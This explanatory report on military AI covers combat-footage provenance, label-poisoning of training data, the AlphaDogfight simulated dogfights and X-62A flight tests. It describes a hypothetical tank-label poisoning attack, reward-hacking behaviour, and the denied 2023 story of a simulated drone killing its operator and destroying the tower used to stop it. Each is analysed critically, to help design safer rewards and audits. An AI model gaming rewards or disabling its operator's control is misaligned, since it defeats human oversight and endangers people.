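| Use | An integrator adapts the model and installs it on a drone | Any further training, and the model version on each drone |

Investigators would work backwards from the drone's records, which identify the model version, to the developer's records, which identify the dataset used to train it. They could then search that dataset for tractors labelled as guns, find out who labelled them and compare the clips with the original video. If the seller cannot trace a clip to its original, investigators can still see that the label is wrong, but they may not be able to tell whether the labeller was careless or an earlier edit had removed the footage showing that the object was a tractor.

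Developers want short, uniform clips for training and often strip out the date and location, which investigators need as evidence. Herranz proposes first storing an unaltered original securely, then making a separate, traceable copy for training. This is sensible because the training copy can stay anonymous while a few authorised people can still trace it.

A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the contents of a file, helps to protect the original. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash. If the crew's unit records the hash on the night of the flight, anyone with the file can later confirm that it is unchanged. The hash cannot show that the scene was what it seemed, or that nobody altered the video before the unit calculated it.

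Even with complete records, investigators can rarely trace an error to a single frame, because millions of frames adjust the same numerical values in the model. They can instead remove a suspect batch of labels, retrain the model and see whether the error disappears. This is expensive, and it works only if the developer kept a list of the frames used to train each version.

Tracing becomes harder when models produce data for other models. A company could use a combat-trained model to generate images and sell them as synthetic data without mentioning Ukraine. A developer who trained on those images might then end up with a model that confuses tractors with guns, without ever having knowingly bought combat footage. Herranz wants records and contract terms to also cover models and data derived in this way.

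Some public datasets already document part of this chain. *Z-FPV-v1* is a collection of images for detecting "waiter" drones, small attack drones that lie in wait for a target. According to its description, the collectors assembled it from publicly available footage. The description also includes its single class of object and its intended uses, and developers must request access. Enabled Intelligence has said less publicly about the origin of a far larger collection. Still, "publicly available" does not show who filmed a clip or what they cut.

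Enabled Intelligence may tell customers more in private. The US Department of Defense's directive requires auditable data sources for AI in weapon systems, so an American weapons programme would have good reason to insist on knowing where the data came from. A supplier can have sound security reasons for not telling a journalist its source, but they hardly apply to an auditor with a security clearance.

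### Tampered footage and labels

Provenance, the record of where data came from and what happened to them, also helps buyers judge the risk of tampering. An opponent can use decoys and false signals to distort what the camera records, alter a recording on its way to the archive, or change the labels afterwards. If a collection is built from online video, anyone can also post a doctored clip in the hope that the collector will include it.

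A small, targeted change to the labels is the hardest to notice. If an attacker took a hypothetical collection of 100,000 labelled tanks and relabelled as background 500 that had the same painted mark, a model trained on the collection might learn to ignore any tank with that mark. Its score on tanks without the mark would barely change, because the attacker altered only 0.5 percent of the labels.

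Checking a random sample helps if the sample is large enough. If 0.5 percent of labels have been altered, a buyer who checks 200 has about a 37 percent chance of finding none of the altered ones (0.995²⁰⁰). Checking 1,000 reduces that chance to less than 1 percent, but the buyer would typically find only about five altered labels, which would look like ordinary mistakes. Records of who labelled each clip and when might show that all five came from one account in one week, but a buyer who receives only the clips and labels cannot check this.

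Even genuine, carefully labelled footage may not suit its next use. No single war could supply footage of every kind of weather and terrain. The Ukrainian footage has no jungle, for example, although Kant told DefenseScoop that it includes "every weather condition, every terrain type".

### The people in the recordings

UNITED24 Media describes videos of attacks on soldiers, including one who jumps and a driver who swerves to avoid a drone. For a developer, these clips are examples of evasive movement, but some also show people in the last seconds of their lives.

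Consent cannot settle who may use such footage, because civilians filmed by a drone have no way to give or refuse it, and enemy soldiers will not agree to help improve a targeting system. Herranz argues that military use may be lawful without consent if the collection had lawful authority and met the tests of necessity, distinction and proportionality. Each later use would then need its own justification. That seems right, because the emergency that justified filming a street during an attack does not justify selling the video to a delivery company.

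The people on film also have different interests:

- Civilians may be identifiable even when their faces are too small to see. A house, a car and a daily route can be enough, and a leak could expose someone in occupied territory who helped Ukrainian troops.
- Prisoners have specific protection under the Third Geneva Convention, which requires the state holding them to shield them from insults and public curiosity. A restricted sale to a software company is not obviously public, so the rule may not reach it.
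- The dead cannot object, but their families may want the footage withheld from sale and also kept safe, because it could help to identify a missing relative. Deleting it would protect privacy and destroy that chance.

Any of these recordings may also be evidence of a war crime or help clear someone accused of one, so both victims and accused soldiers have a reason to want the original preserved.

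Herranz would ban trade in video of people by default. This would protect privacy well, but a model needs examples of civilians, medics and surrendering soldiers to tell them apart from fighters. It may be better to allow this footage for narrow purposes, such as testing whether a system recognises surrender, and forbid its resale.

The trade also affects the soldiers who recorded the video. OCHI's developers first built the system to show commanders the feeds from all nearby crews on one screen and only later saw its value for training AI, Gizmodo reports. Crews who shared video to help the next unit did not necessarily expect it to become a product, and they had little freedom to refuse because soldiers record under orders. A leak of their footage could endanger crews who still work the same way.

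### Open trade or control

Equipment and jamming change constantly, which is a strong argument for trading combat footage quickly. Western developers have relied on satellite images, terrain footage and mock-up targets, while Ukraine keeps updating its data from the battlefield, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*. Russia's developers now have combat footage too, and a slow licensing process could leave Ukraine's allies training their systems on outdated footage.

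Allies also have trouble producing such data. Lawfare reports that US warships generate about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, and that the Navy captures too little of it to train any model. Foreign companies such as Germany's Lancelot Systems already work in Ukraine. A ready-labelled collection could save a small company years of work.

The argument that private sales bring Ukraine income is weaker. Outsiders don't know the source or the terms, so they can't tell whether any of Enabled Intelligence's revenue reaches Ukraine. State licensing would at least let the government set a price or, as in the British agreement, ask for technical help in return. Paying suppliers by the hour of footage, or by how unusual it is, would also reward them for more fighting. Herranz suggests linking payments to later revenue, Ukrainian technical capacity and reconstruction instead.

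One reason to control the trade in combat footage is that a release is hard to undo. A seller cannot recall a copied video, and even if a platform keeps its footage locked, a model trained there retains what it learned when it leaves. An opponent who obtained the model could test camouflage against it until something worked. Resilience Media cites a warning from Mariarosaria Taddeo of the University of Oxford that AI is a "fragile technology". A government may also find it hard to enforce limits on a company it needs. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), private firms already manage, and in some cases dominate, digital infrastructure that armed forces rely on.

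Experience from the war in Ukraine has already influenced products for use elsewhere. The Seattle company BRINC designed its Lemur drones to break through windows and marketed them to American police for use against active shooters. In Ukraine they helped to search for survivors after missile attacks, and the Lemur 2 incorporates some feedback from there, according to a magazine article reposted on The Lowdown Blog (2023). This example is fairly benign, and it involved lessons from users rather than combat video. A model trained to find people hiding under trees could help rescuers or border police in other countries.

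The need for speed justifies giving vetted developers quick access to combat footage, and sellers can provide it without concealing the source. A seller could attach a sealed record of each collection's origin, edits and labels with little delay to the sale, if suppliers kept those records from the start. Buyers and independent auditors could see the details, while the public could see a general summary. The record would give investigators names and dates to start from, though it would not settle who is legally responsible for harm, which states are debating at the United Nations.

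## AlphaDogfight: learning to fight by trial and error in simulation

Software can learn from combat footage to recognise an aircraft but not to outfly one, so developers of air combat programs have mostly used reinforcement learning in simulation. The best-known public example is the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2019 and 2020. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental research for the US military, chose eight teams to build programs that could fly a simulated F-16 fighter in a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft. In the final, a program from a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

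The contest was a first step towards Air Combat Evolution, a DARPA programme that later used machine-learning software to fly a real fighter, the X-62A. Lockheed Martin, the runner-up, and the laboratory that ran the contest both published detailed accounts, so outsiders can trace particular behaviour to particular rewards.

### Eight teams and a simulated F-16

The teams ranged from large defence contractors to a four-person firm and had less than a year to prepare, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). Some used hand-written rules and others relied entirely on machine learning. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator, supplied practice opponents and hosted the events.

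At the first trial, in November 2019, the programs struggled just to fly the aircraft. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, the programme manager, says in Aviation Week's *DARPA* that by January 2020 their flying looked to DARPA's pilots a lot like basic fighter manoeuvres. The final took place online because of the pandemic, over three days in August 2020. The programs fought the laboratory's opponents, then each other, and the best four went into a knockout tournament. Heron beat Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the deciding match and then faced the pilot.

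An agent is a program that acts in an environment. The simulator gave each agent the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, and accepted stick, rudder and throttle commands up to 50 times per simulated second. The only other aircraft was always the enemy, so the agent had nothing to detect or identify, and the contest tested flying and tactics but not perception.

### Why hits were too rare to learn from

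The contest replaced the gun with a narrow cone extending from the aircraft's nose. An opponent took damage whenever it was within one degree of dead ahead and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, the paper on Lockheed Martin's agent, give the rule, with the distance *d* in feet:

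damage per second = (3000 − *d*) / 2500

The opponent lost 0.8 points of health per second at a distance of 1,000 feet, but only 0.2 at 2,500 feet. An aircraft that started with a health of 1 would last 1.25 seconds at the shorter distance and 5 seconds at the longer one. Aircraft took no damage at distances under 500 feet or over 3,000 feet. An agent won when its opponent's health reached zero or the opponent dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet, a floor that pilots call the hard deck. If neither agent had won after five minutes, the fight was a draw.

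An untrained agent would almost never score under this rule. If its nose pointed in a random direction, it would point within one degree of the opponent about once in 13,000 tries, and the distance would also have to be right. The drone in Goecks and colleagues' landing experiment had the same problem. Pope and colleagues solved it with reward shaping, mainly by rewarding the agent for getting into a good position.

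Developers still use shaping for air combat. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) describes a reward of 1,000 points for a win and minus 1,000 for a defeat, with smaller terms for pointing at the enemy and avoiding missiles. It argues that rewarding only the final result often makes exploration very inefficient and training unstable. *DRG-MAPPO* (2026) uses a similar mixture. But shaping isn't always necessary. The first paper cites an earlier team that trained agents for long-range combat on kill results alone, and the Johns Hopkins laboratory found another way to help its agents through the early stages of training.

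### Staged opponents and self-play

The laboratory's alternative was curriculum learning, in which an agent starts with an easy version of a task and moves to harder versions as it improves. In a dogfight, much of the difficulty comes from the opponent. The laboratory built opponents at four levels:

- Zombie flew straight and level at a fixed speed, like a cruise missile.
- Rosie made small changes of height and speed at set times.
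- BUD FSM recognised the state of the fight and chose a scripted response, roughly as a novice pilot might.
- AlphaMav0 learned by reinforcement learning and stood in for an expert pilot.

Once an agent can beat the best of a fixed set of opponents, it has little more to learn from them. Self-play avoids this by training the agent against earlier versions of itself. In the laboratory's training system, the Coliseum, the agent fights a collection of frozen past versions. When it wins often enough, the system adds a frozen copy of it to the collection and continues training, so the opponents improve along with the agent.

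The Coliseum selects strong opponents more often than weak ones, using Elo ratings, which estimate skill from results, as in chess. It keeps the opponents varied because an agent that fought only its latest copy might learn a trick that worked only against that copy. After each successful stage, the system also makes the practice task more like the full dogfight.

DeMay and colleagues argue that a good curriculum can make reward shaping unnecessary. They warn that shaped rewards often encourage behaviour the designers did not intend. Shaping can also keep an agent from finding the best solution, because the developer has already specified part of the solution. But a curriculum also depends on human choices, since someone has to decide which tasks are easy and what they should lead to. Self-play cannot reveal an error in the simulator's physics or scoring, because every opponent flies under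 the same rules.

The contestants mixed these methods. Heron trained its agent against a league of 102 other agents with different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. Its lead developer, Benjamin Bell, told Aviation Week that this variety let the agent beat any opponent it met. Lockheed Martin used self-play and 30 opponents, and made the harder opponents appear more often.

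### Three policies and a selector

Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN, had a hierarchical policy, which means that one learned policy chose among several others. Three policies could each fly a whole fight alone, but their rewards gave them different styles:

- The control zone policy tried to get behind the opponent, into a region off its tail from which the opponent could not shake it.
- The aggressive shooter earned more for close shots, so it went for the most damage even when that exposed it to a counter-attack.
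- The conservative shooter earned the same for a hit at any distance, so it tended to hold a firing position even when each shot did little damage.

Ten times a second, a selector chose one of the three policies. The engineers trained and froze the policies first, then trained the selector with a reward that closely resembled the contest's damage rule. This division made learning easier. The policies needed plenty of guidance because they had to learn to fly, but the selector had only three options and could learn from a reward closer to the real score.

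Which of the three policies did best depended on the opponent and the starting position. The submitted agent, which combined the three, fought 100 test fights against each shooter policy flying alone. It beat the conservative one 62–26 and the aggressive one 65–16, with the rest drawn. These scores probably overstate its advantage a little, because the team chose this version from 13 partly for its results in the same tests.

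In another version, the selector learned only from hits given and received, with no reward for pointing at the opponent or penalty for flying low. In 300 test fights, it won 91 more than it lost. Two later versions, which had the same three policies and kept the extra reward terms, won 119 and 126 more than they lost. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the mix of starting positions also changed, but it suggests that the extra terms helped even the selector.

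### How one missing term produced head-on attacks

The control zone policy's reward for position depended on two angles: how far the agent's nose pointed away from the opponent, and how far the agent was from the opponent's tail, which depended on the way the opponent was facing. For the two shooters, the engineers replaced this reward with one that depended only on the first angle. The table gives the approximate values.

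| Situation | Position reward, control zone policy | Pointing reward, shooter policies |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the opponent, nose on it | +1 | 0, the maximum |
| Head on, nose on the opponent | −1 | 0, the maximum |
| Opponent directly behind, nose pointing away | −1 | −1 |

A head-on approach was as bad for the control zone policy as having an opponent on its tail, but for the shooters it was as good as an attack from behind, which takes much more manoeuvring to set up. The shooters still lost points whenever the opponent's nose was pointed at them, but they could offset the loss with hits. They learned to attack from every side, including head on.

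Heron's agent also attacked its opponent head on, firing and then swerving away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, the Center for Public Integrity reports. To prevent accidents, human pilots in training must normally stay 500 feet apart and avoid facing each other directly. Distance also matters in combat, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris, but the contest's damage rule did not account for this.

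Head-on attacks were a valid way to win the contest, where a win with almost no health left counted the same as a win without damage. That scoring makes little sense with a pilot on board but might make sense for a cheap, uncrewed aircraft. The losing pilot said that he would "love" to have an autonomous system take a head-on shot. Pope and colleagues suggest that PHANG-MAN might suit situations in which self-preservation matters most.

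Whoever writes the reward function has to make such judgements, even if only by leaving a term out. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) makes one explicitly. It gives the reward for success in a simulated dogfight only when a missile brings down the opponent, and gives none for ramming.

### Where people shaped the training

Fighter pilots advised Lockheed Martin's engineers on the control zone policy's reward. The idea of a control zone also comes from pilots, and its approximate dimensions come from a Navy training manual. Experts, including a former pilot and an Air Force officer, watched playbacks of a few fights by each trained policy. The engineers revised the rewards and trained again until they were satisfied. The engineers also chose the practice opponents, some of which imitated rival teams' agents.

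This is human feedback, but it reached the machine indirectly. An expert might say that a policy turned away too early, and an engineer then had to translate that remark into a change in a formula. In preference learning, which later flight experiments used, a program does that translation. A hand-written formula is easier to inspect, and Pope and colleagues published theirs with a list of versions. They did not publish the experts' comments, so it is hard to tell whether a given change came from a pilot or an engineer.

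A few playbacks are also a small sample of the tens of thousands of fights in a training run, so they can show how a policy usually behaves but are unlikely to include its rare mistakes. An expert who sees a policy act sensibly under practice conditions may not notice that the contest will reward different behavior.

Lockheed Martin's agent had this kind of problem. Exchanges of fire usually ended too quickly for the agents to get much practice shooting, so the engineers multiplied both aircraft's health by ten when they trained the two shooters. An agent could break off an attack and return later in training, but a single exchange could decide the fight in the contest. The agent also received no information about the opponent's remaining health, so it could not treat a nearly beaten opponent differently from an undamaged one.

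In the final, PHANG-MAN tended to break off inside 800 feet to prepare for the next exchange, while Heron's agent kept attacking. Many fights ended with Heron's aircraft almost out of health. PHANG-MAN scored 7 percent more shots, but from further away, where each shot did less damage under the rules. Pope and colleagues suspect that the tenfold health caused this, and concede that they inadvertently trained the agent to give away near victories.

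Bell instead believes that Heron's agent kept the target in the cone for longer because it flew more smoothly, sending commands about 10 times a second where Lockheed Martin's sent 50. Both explanations could be partly true, but Lockheed Martin's higher number of shots fits the first one better.

### A difference of one part in a million

Engineers at Lockheed Martin also found that an agent could win a fight on one computer and lose the same fight on another. They had trained it on one type of graphics processor and were running it on a different type. Given the same inputs, the network's outputs differed by about 0.000001 between the two. The agent made 50 decisions a second, and these differences accumulated until the simulated aircraft was in a completely different position.

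Pope and colleagues guessed that the processors rounded numbers differently. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, explain how this happens in language models, which rely on the same kind of arithmetic. A computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

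Different processors add numbers in different orders. Cooper and colleagues ran the same calculations on three types of processor and found maximum differences between 0.000027% and 0.00049% of the output's size, the same range Lockheed Martin saw.

A difference this small matters only if something magnifies it. Young and Pugeault (2024) showed in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that learned policies can do this. They used several methods, including Lockheed Martin's, to train policies to control simulated bodies, then changed the starting state very slightly. On simple tasks, Lockheed Martin's method produced policies that corrected the change. On walking and running tasks, all the methods produced chaotic behaviour, in which a small difference grows exponentially. In one case, tilting a walking figure's torso by 0.0005 degrees clearly changed its walk after 50 steps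 and could change the total score considerably.

Even a difference of one part in a million can quickly become large if it grows exponentially. If it doubles every half second, 20 doublings make it about 1.05 million (2²⁰) times larger in 10 seconds, and a dogfight could last up to 300 seconds.

To address this, Lockheed Martin's engineers trained all the policies with the inputs cut to six decimal places and the commands to two. A command of 0.4731862 on one processor and 0.4731871 on another then becomes 0.47 on both. The submitted agent used this method throughout and had the best test results of the 13 versions, so the loss of precision does not seem to have hurt its flying.

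Truncating outputs to two decimal places cannot remove every difference between processors. If one processor produces 0.4699996 and the other 0.4700004, truncation gives 0.46 and 0.47, which makes the difference more than ten thousand times larger. For outputs that differ by one part in a million, this should happen to about one command in 10,000. With four commands 50 times a second, that would be about once every 50 seconds if the commands were evenly spread over their range. Pope and colleagues did not report how many fights still came out differently. Cooper and colleagues have a more thorough solution, which fixes the order of the additions. For the calculations they tested, it produced bit-for-bit identical outputs on all three types of processor.

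This sensitivity makes individual fights hard to reproduce, although the agent's average could have stayed the same, since some wins became losses and some losses became wins. Testers therefore need to use the same type of processor that the aircraft will carry. An investigator who replays an accident on an office computer could see the agent do something different and wrongly conclude that the software was not at fault. A real aircraft's sensors also have errors far larger than one part in a million, so a policy that could not tolerate small errors would have trouble as soon as it left the simulator.

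### What the 5–0 result shows

The human pilot, whom DARPA identified only by the call sign Banger, had graduated from the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course and had flown the aircraft for more than 2,000 hours. All five fights started from neutral positions, and he never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity. In the first four, Heron's agent won quickly with accurate shots as the aircraft met. In the fifth, Banger turned sharply to avoid those shots and drew the agent down towards the hard deck. The plan was sensible because Heron's agents had hit the hard deck in almost half of their defensive situations at earlier trials, but Heron had since worked on the fault, and the agent won again.

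Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the same course 5–0, even though it had just lost to Heron's by a wide margin. Beating a human pilot in this simulator therefore did not require Heron's particular training methods. Attacks from head on and from the side were important to both agents' success.

Five fights are a small sample, however. A pilot who would win 45 percent of such fights on average still has about a 5 percent chance of losing five in a row (0.55⁵). If the ten fights against the two agents count as one series, a pilot who would win 26 percent has about the same chance of losing all ten (0.74¹⁰). Both calculations assume the fights were independent, which they were not. How one-sided Banger's losses were is stronger evidence than the score.

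The conditions favoured the agent in several ways:

- It had perfect information about both aircraft. The laboratory gave the pilot a display with matching information, including a marker that pointed to an opponent out of view, but he had to read it while flying.
- Banger flew with a virtual-reality headset and replica controls. He did not feel the forces of a hard turn, which spared him physical strain but also took away cues that pilots use.
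- The simulation had no 500-foot safety zone around each aircraft. Banger said that years of training under that rule had made him uncomfortable with the close passes that the agent exploited.
- The cone took the place of a gun, so the agent never had to decide when to pull the trigger. Bell admits that data for learning this would have been very sparse.

The pilot, Banger, had one advantage over the agents because he had watched the earlier matches and could change his tactics between fights, while the agents could not learn during the event.

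Justin Mock, a weapons-school graduate who commentated on the final, called the agent's aiming "superhuman" but said that the simulation was a long way from real F-16 combat training (Aviation Today, 2020). Javorsek warned that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed" and that the agent might have exploited some "weird digital artifact" (The Next Web, *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight*, 2020). A flaw in the simulator could have helped the agent win every fight without anyone noticing.

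The trials show that reinforcement learning can produce very precise flying and effective tactics in less than a year when the rules are fixed and the information is complete. DARPA's acting deputy director, David Honey, said the tools were ready for weapons system designers to use. That may have been reasonable for the training methods, but the contest gave little evidence about how the agents would perform with faulty sensors, several aircraft or an opponent they first had to identify. Shield AI, which now supplies mission software for one of the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, bought Heron in July 2021, according to Janes.

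### The drone that "killed" its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that had attacked its operator. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but the operator sometimes refused permission to attack, so the drone killed the operator. When the trainers began to deduct points for that, he said, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop its attacks.

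The story spread around the world within days, but no such simulation had taken place. Hamilton told the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had organised the conference, that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run such a simulation, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact could not establish who had devised the thought experiment and found no evidence that the events had occurred (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023).

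Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, doubted that it could have happened as described. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took a position between them in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023). He said that trained agents often do surprising things, usually because they follow a badly written reward literally and rarely because they understand their situation and turn against a controller. His example was a program that learned to pause Tetris just before it would have lost.

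Scharre's version is more likely because of how trial and error works. A policy would learn to attack its operator only if it did so by chance in the simulator, scored more points afterwards, and repeated this often enough for the training program to reinforce the behaviour. Someone would first have had to program the simulator so that the drone could destroy the operator and the tower, and could fire freely once they were gone.

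But if someone did build such a simulator, the reward in Hamilton's story would be a bad choice. Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys. It finds ten sites, but its operator forbids three of the attacks. The table below compares its scores under three invented reward rules.

| Reward rule | Obeys the operator | Kills the operator | Destroys the tower |
|---|---|---|---|
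| 10 points per site destroyed | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, minus 50 for killing the operator | 70 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 points per site that the operator approved | 70 | 0 | 0 |

The second rule closes only one of the two loopholes. A smaller penalty would close neither, since a deduction of 20 points would leave the drone with 80, still more than it could earn by obeying. The third rule works better because it makes the operator's approval part of the goal, so the drone gains nothing by preventing a refusal. However, the drone could still earn more by presenting doubtful sites in a way that persuaded the operator to approve them.

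The War Zone asked why the designers in the story would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could have made such attacks impossible. A safety filter could do this by blocking every weapon release that lacked a current approval, however many points the release might earn, and would be a better protection than any penalty. But a filter can enforce only limits that someone has thought of and can define exactly. A rule against unapproved releases is easy to define, but it would be much harder to write one that stopped Lockheed Martin's agent from letting a nearly beaten opponent escape.

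## The X-62A fighter: taking simulated training into real flight

In December 2022 DARPA's air combat agents moved from simulated F-16s to a real one, the X-62A. Also called VISTA, it is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Its control software can make it handle like another type of aircraft, and an upgrade allowed AI agents to fly it. DARPA had planned to test the agents on smaller aircraft first. Skipping that phase saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

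A safety pilot sits in the cockpit and can switch the agent off, so engineers can fly uncertified software, change it and fly it again soon afterwards.

### The first flights and the dogfights

The first campaign consisted of 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). The laboratory's own agents fought at long range, beyond the pilot's sight, while those from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme flew dogfights. All the opponents were simulated. The ACE agents came from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins laboratory that had hosted the simulated contest.

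Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulation results. DARPA did not describe these differences. The details would be useful because an aircraft that turns wider than the simulated one needs a different correction from one that responds late.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes how the pilots started with defensive manoeuvres and then moved to nose-to-nose attacks. The two aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second from meeting. The agents therefore did not make the passes within 100 feet that Heron's agent had made in simulation.

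Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that officials withheld the win–loss record for "national security" reasons. Hefron said that asking who won did not capture the nuance of the testing. That is reasonable for a programme about flying such software safely, but without the record, outsiders cannot tell how much of the agents' fighting skill carried over from simulation to a real aircraft.

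The published evidence is mostly about safety. The safety pilots never had to switch the agent off during the dogfights, and DARPA claimed in a video that the X-62A never broke human norms for safe flight. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights and sometimes produced a new version within a day.

The agents also had an easier task than a pilot would have in combat. The ACE agents received data about the opponent directly instead of having to gather it with sensors, as the Air Force test pilot Gregory Search explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A description of the opponent might contain fewer than 100 numbers, while real sensors can produce megabits of data every second, with false alarms and gaps. The dogfights tested the agents' control of a real aircraft but, like the simulated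 contest, did not test their perception.

### Have Remy: training in many simulated worlds

Have Remy, a 2025 project of the Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin, set out to test a training method on AI agents that had to steer the X-62A away from an incoming missile. Lockheed Martin first built "dozens of different agents", Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, told Aerospace America magazine. The engineers trained them in simple simulations with randomised scenarios.

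This is domain randomisation. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy π with the highest expected score *J*(π, ξ) in a simulator whose settings ξ stay fixed. With domain randomisation, the training program draws new settings for each simulated flight and looks for the policy with the highest average:

maximise the average of *J*(π, ξ), with ξ drawn at random from chosen ranges

Suppose the real aircraft takes 0.3 seconds to respond to a roll command, but the engineers think the delay is 0.2 seconds. A policy trained only at 0.2 seconds may learn to time its turn for that delay, and will then turn too late in the air. If the delay varies between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds in training, the policy has to learn a turn that works throughout the range, perhaps by starting early and correcting as it goes. It may do slightly worse at 0.2 seconds than a policy trained only at that delay, but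 it should cope with the real aircraft.

Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, hoped that real conditions would be "some intersection" of everything the engineers had randomised. That becomes less likely as the number of settings grows. If the range for each of ten settings has an independent 95 percent chance of containing the true value, all ten true values fall within their ranges only about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). Wider ranges raise the odds but make the task harder to learn. If the simulator leaves out an effect, such as a gust that rolls the aircraft, varying the other settings may not prepare a policy for it.

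The best agents advanced from low- to medium- to high-fidelity simulators. Low-fidelity simulators run fast enough for trial and error on a huge scale. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) claims billions of simulated missions and training that took hours. At one minute each, a billion missions would amount to about 1,900 years of flying. Finishing them in ten hours would require nearly 28,000 missions per second, leaving little time to calculate detailed aerodynamics.

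The more detailed simulators also help catch agents that ranked above the many others by exploiting an error in the first simulator rather than by flying well. A second simulator with different equations is less likely to contain the same error. In the last simulator, the test pilot students sat in the cockpit and watched the agents fly the manoeuvres planned for the real aircraft.

At least five agents then flew on about six flights in autumn 2025. The crew took off manually, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent flew until it escaped the missile, the missile hit, or the aircraft exceeded its safety limits. The crew then took over again. Lockheed Martin counts more than 100 test points, or planned trials, an average of about 17 per flight and, if there were only five agents, about 20 per agent.

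The participants all said that the agents had transferred successfully from simulation to flight, and Lockheed Martin called the transfer "robust". None of them published the share of missiles that the agents avoided. The participants explained that this was not the aim, and that escape was impossible in some scenarios. They could still have reported how often each agent escaped from the same starting conditions in the simulator and in the air. Matching rates would have supported the claim of transfer, even if both were low.

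The missile was still simulated during the real flights, so the flights could reveal errors in the aircraft model but not in the missile model. For example, if the simulated missile turned too slowly at the end of its flight, an agent could learn to evade it with a late, hard turn. That turn would also work in the flight test if the test used the same missile model.

### The turn that the crew did not expect

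The agents mostly flew recognisable evasive manoeuvres, such as weaving, or rolling upside down and pulling. Wang described an exception, an "extremely nauseating" flight in which the agent turned left by banking right and pushing the stick forward. A pilot would normally bank left and pull back, which presses the crew into their seats. The agent's method produced negative g, so the crew floated against their straps until the turn became a dive.

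Like the head-on attacks in the simulated contest, the turn may have come from a reward with a missing term. If the reward counts only escaping the missile, a pushed turn scores as well as a pulled one. Pilots avoid pushed turns because people tolerate negative g badly and an F-16's structure can withstand less negative g than positive g.

A manoeuvre can be surprising even if the training transferred correctly. If the agent made the same turn in the simulator, the simulator predicted its behaviour correctly, and the people who reviewed it missed the turn or accepted it. If the agent pulled in the simulator but pushed in the air, something in the real aircraft changed its choice, which would be more worrying. The published accounts do not establish which happened. Lockheed Martin says that the students gave feedback on monitoring software that measures how closely an agent's flying matches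 its simulated performance. Such software could show which case occurred.

An agent's turn can surprise the people nearby even if the simulator predicted it. A safety pilot floating out of the seat is less ready to take over, and a pilot flying alongside needs to know which way the agent will go. In an uncrewed aircraft, the same turn might be an advantage, since an opponent would not expect it either. Whoever sets the limits for a particular aircraft has to weigh the risks against this advantage, and the people who trained the agent may not know who will be flying beside it.

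### From flight logs back to the simulator

Lockheed Martin says its engineers recreated the agents' flight behaviour in simulation, then wrote and tested updates within hours, a cycle it calls "fly-fix-fly". In 2022, AFRL described a similar routine in which its team updated agents with data from one flight and flew them again the same day.

The aircraft records its position, speed and attitude many times a second, along with the agent's commands. Engineers can feed the recorded commands into the simulator and see whether the simulated aircraft follows the recorded path. If it doesn't, they adjust the simulator's settings until the two paths match as closely as possible.

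A simple model of rolling shows how this works. If an aircraft responds to a commanded roll rate *u* with a lag τ, its actual roll rate after *t* seconds is:

roll rate = *u*(1 − e^(−*t*/τ))

Suppose the simulator uses a lag of 0.2 seconds and the agent commands a roll rate of 90 degrees per second. After 0.3 seconds, the simulated aircraft should be rolling at about 70 degrees per second. If the flight log shows only 47 degrees per second, a lag of 0.4 seconds fits much better. The engineers correct the setting and train the agent again, perhaps with random values around 0.4 instead of 0.2. With flight data, they can use a narrower range that is more likely to contain the true value.

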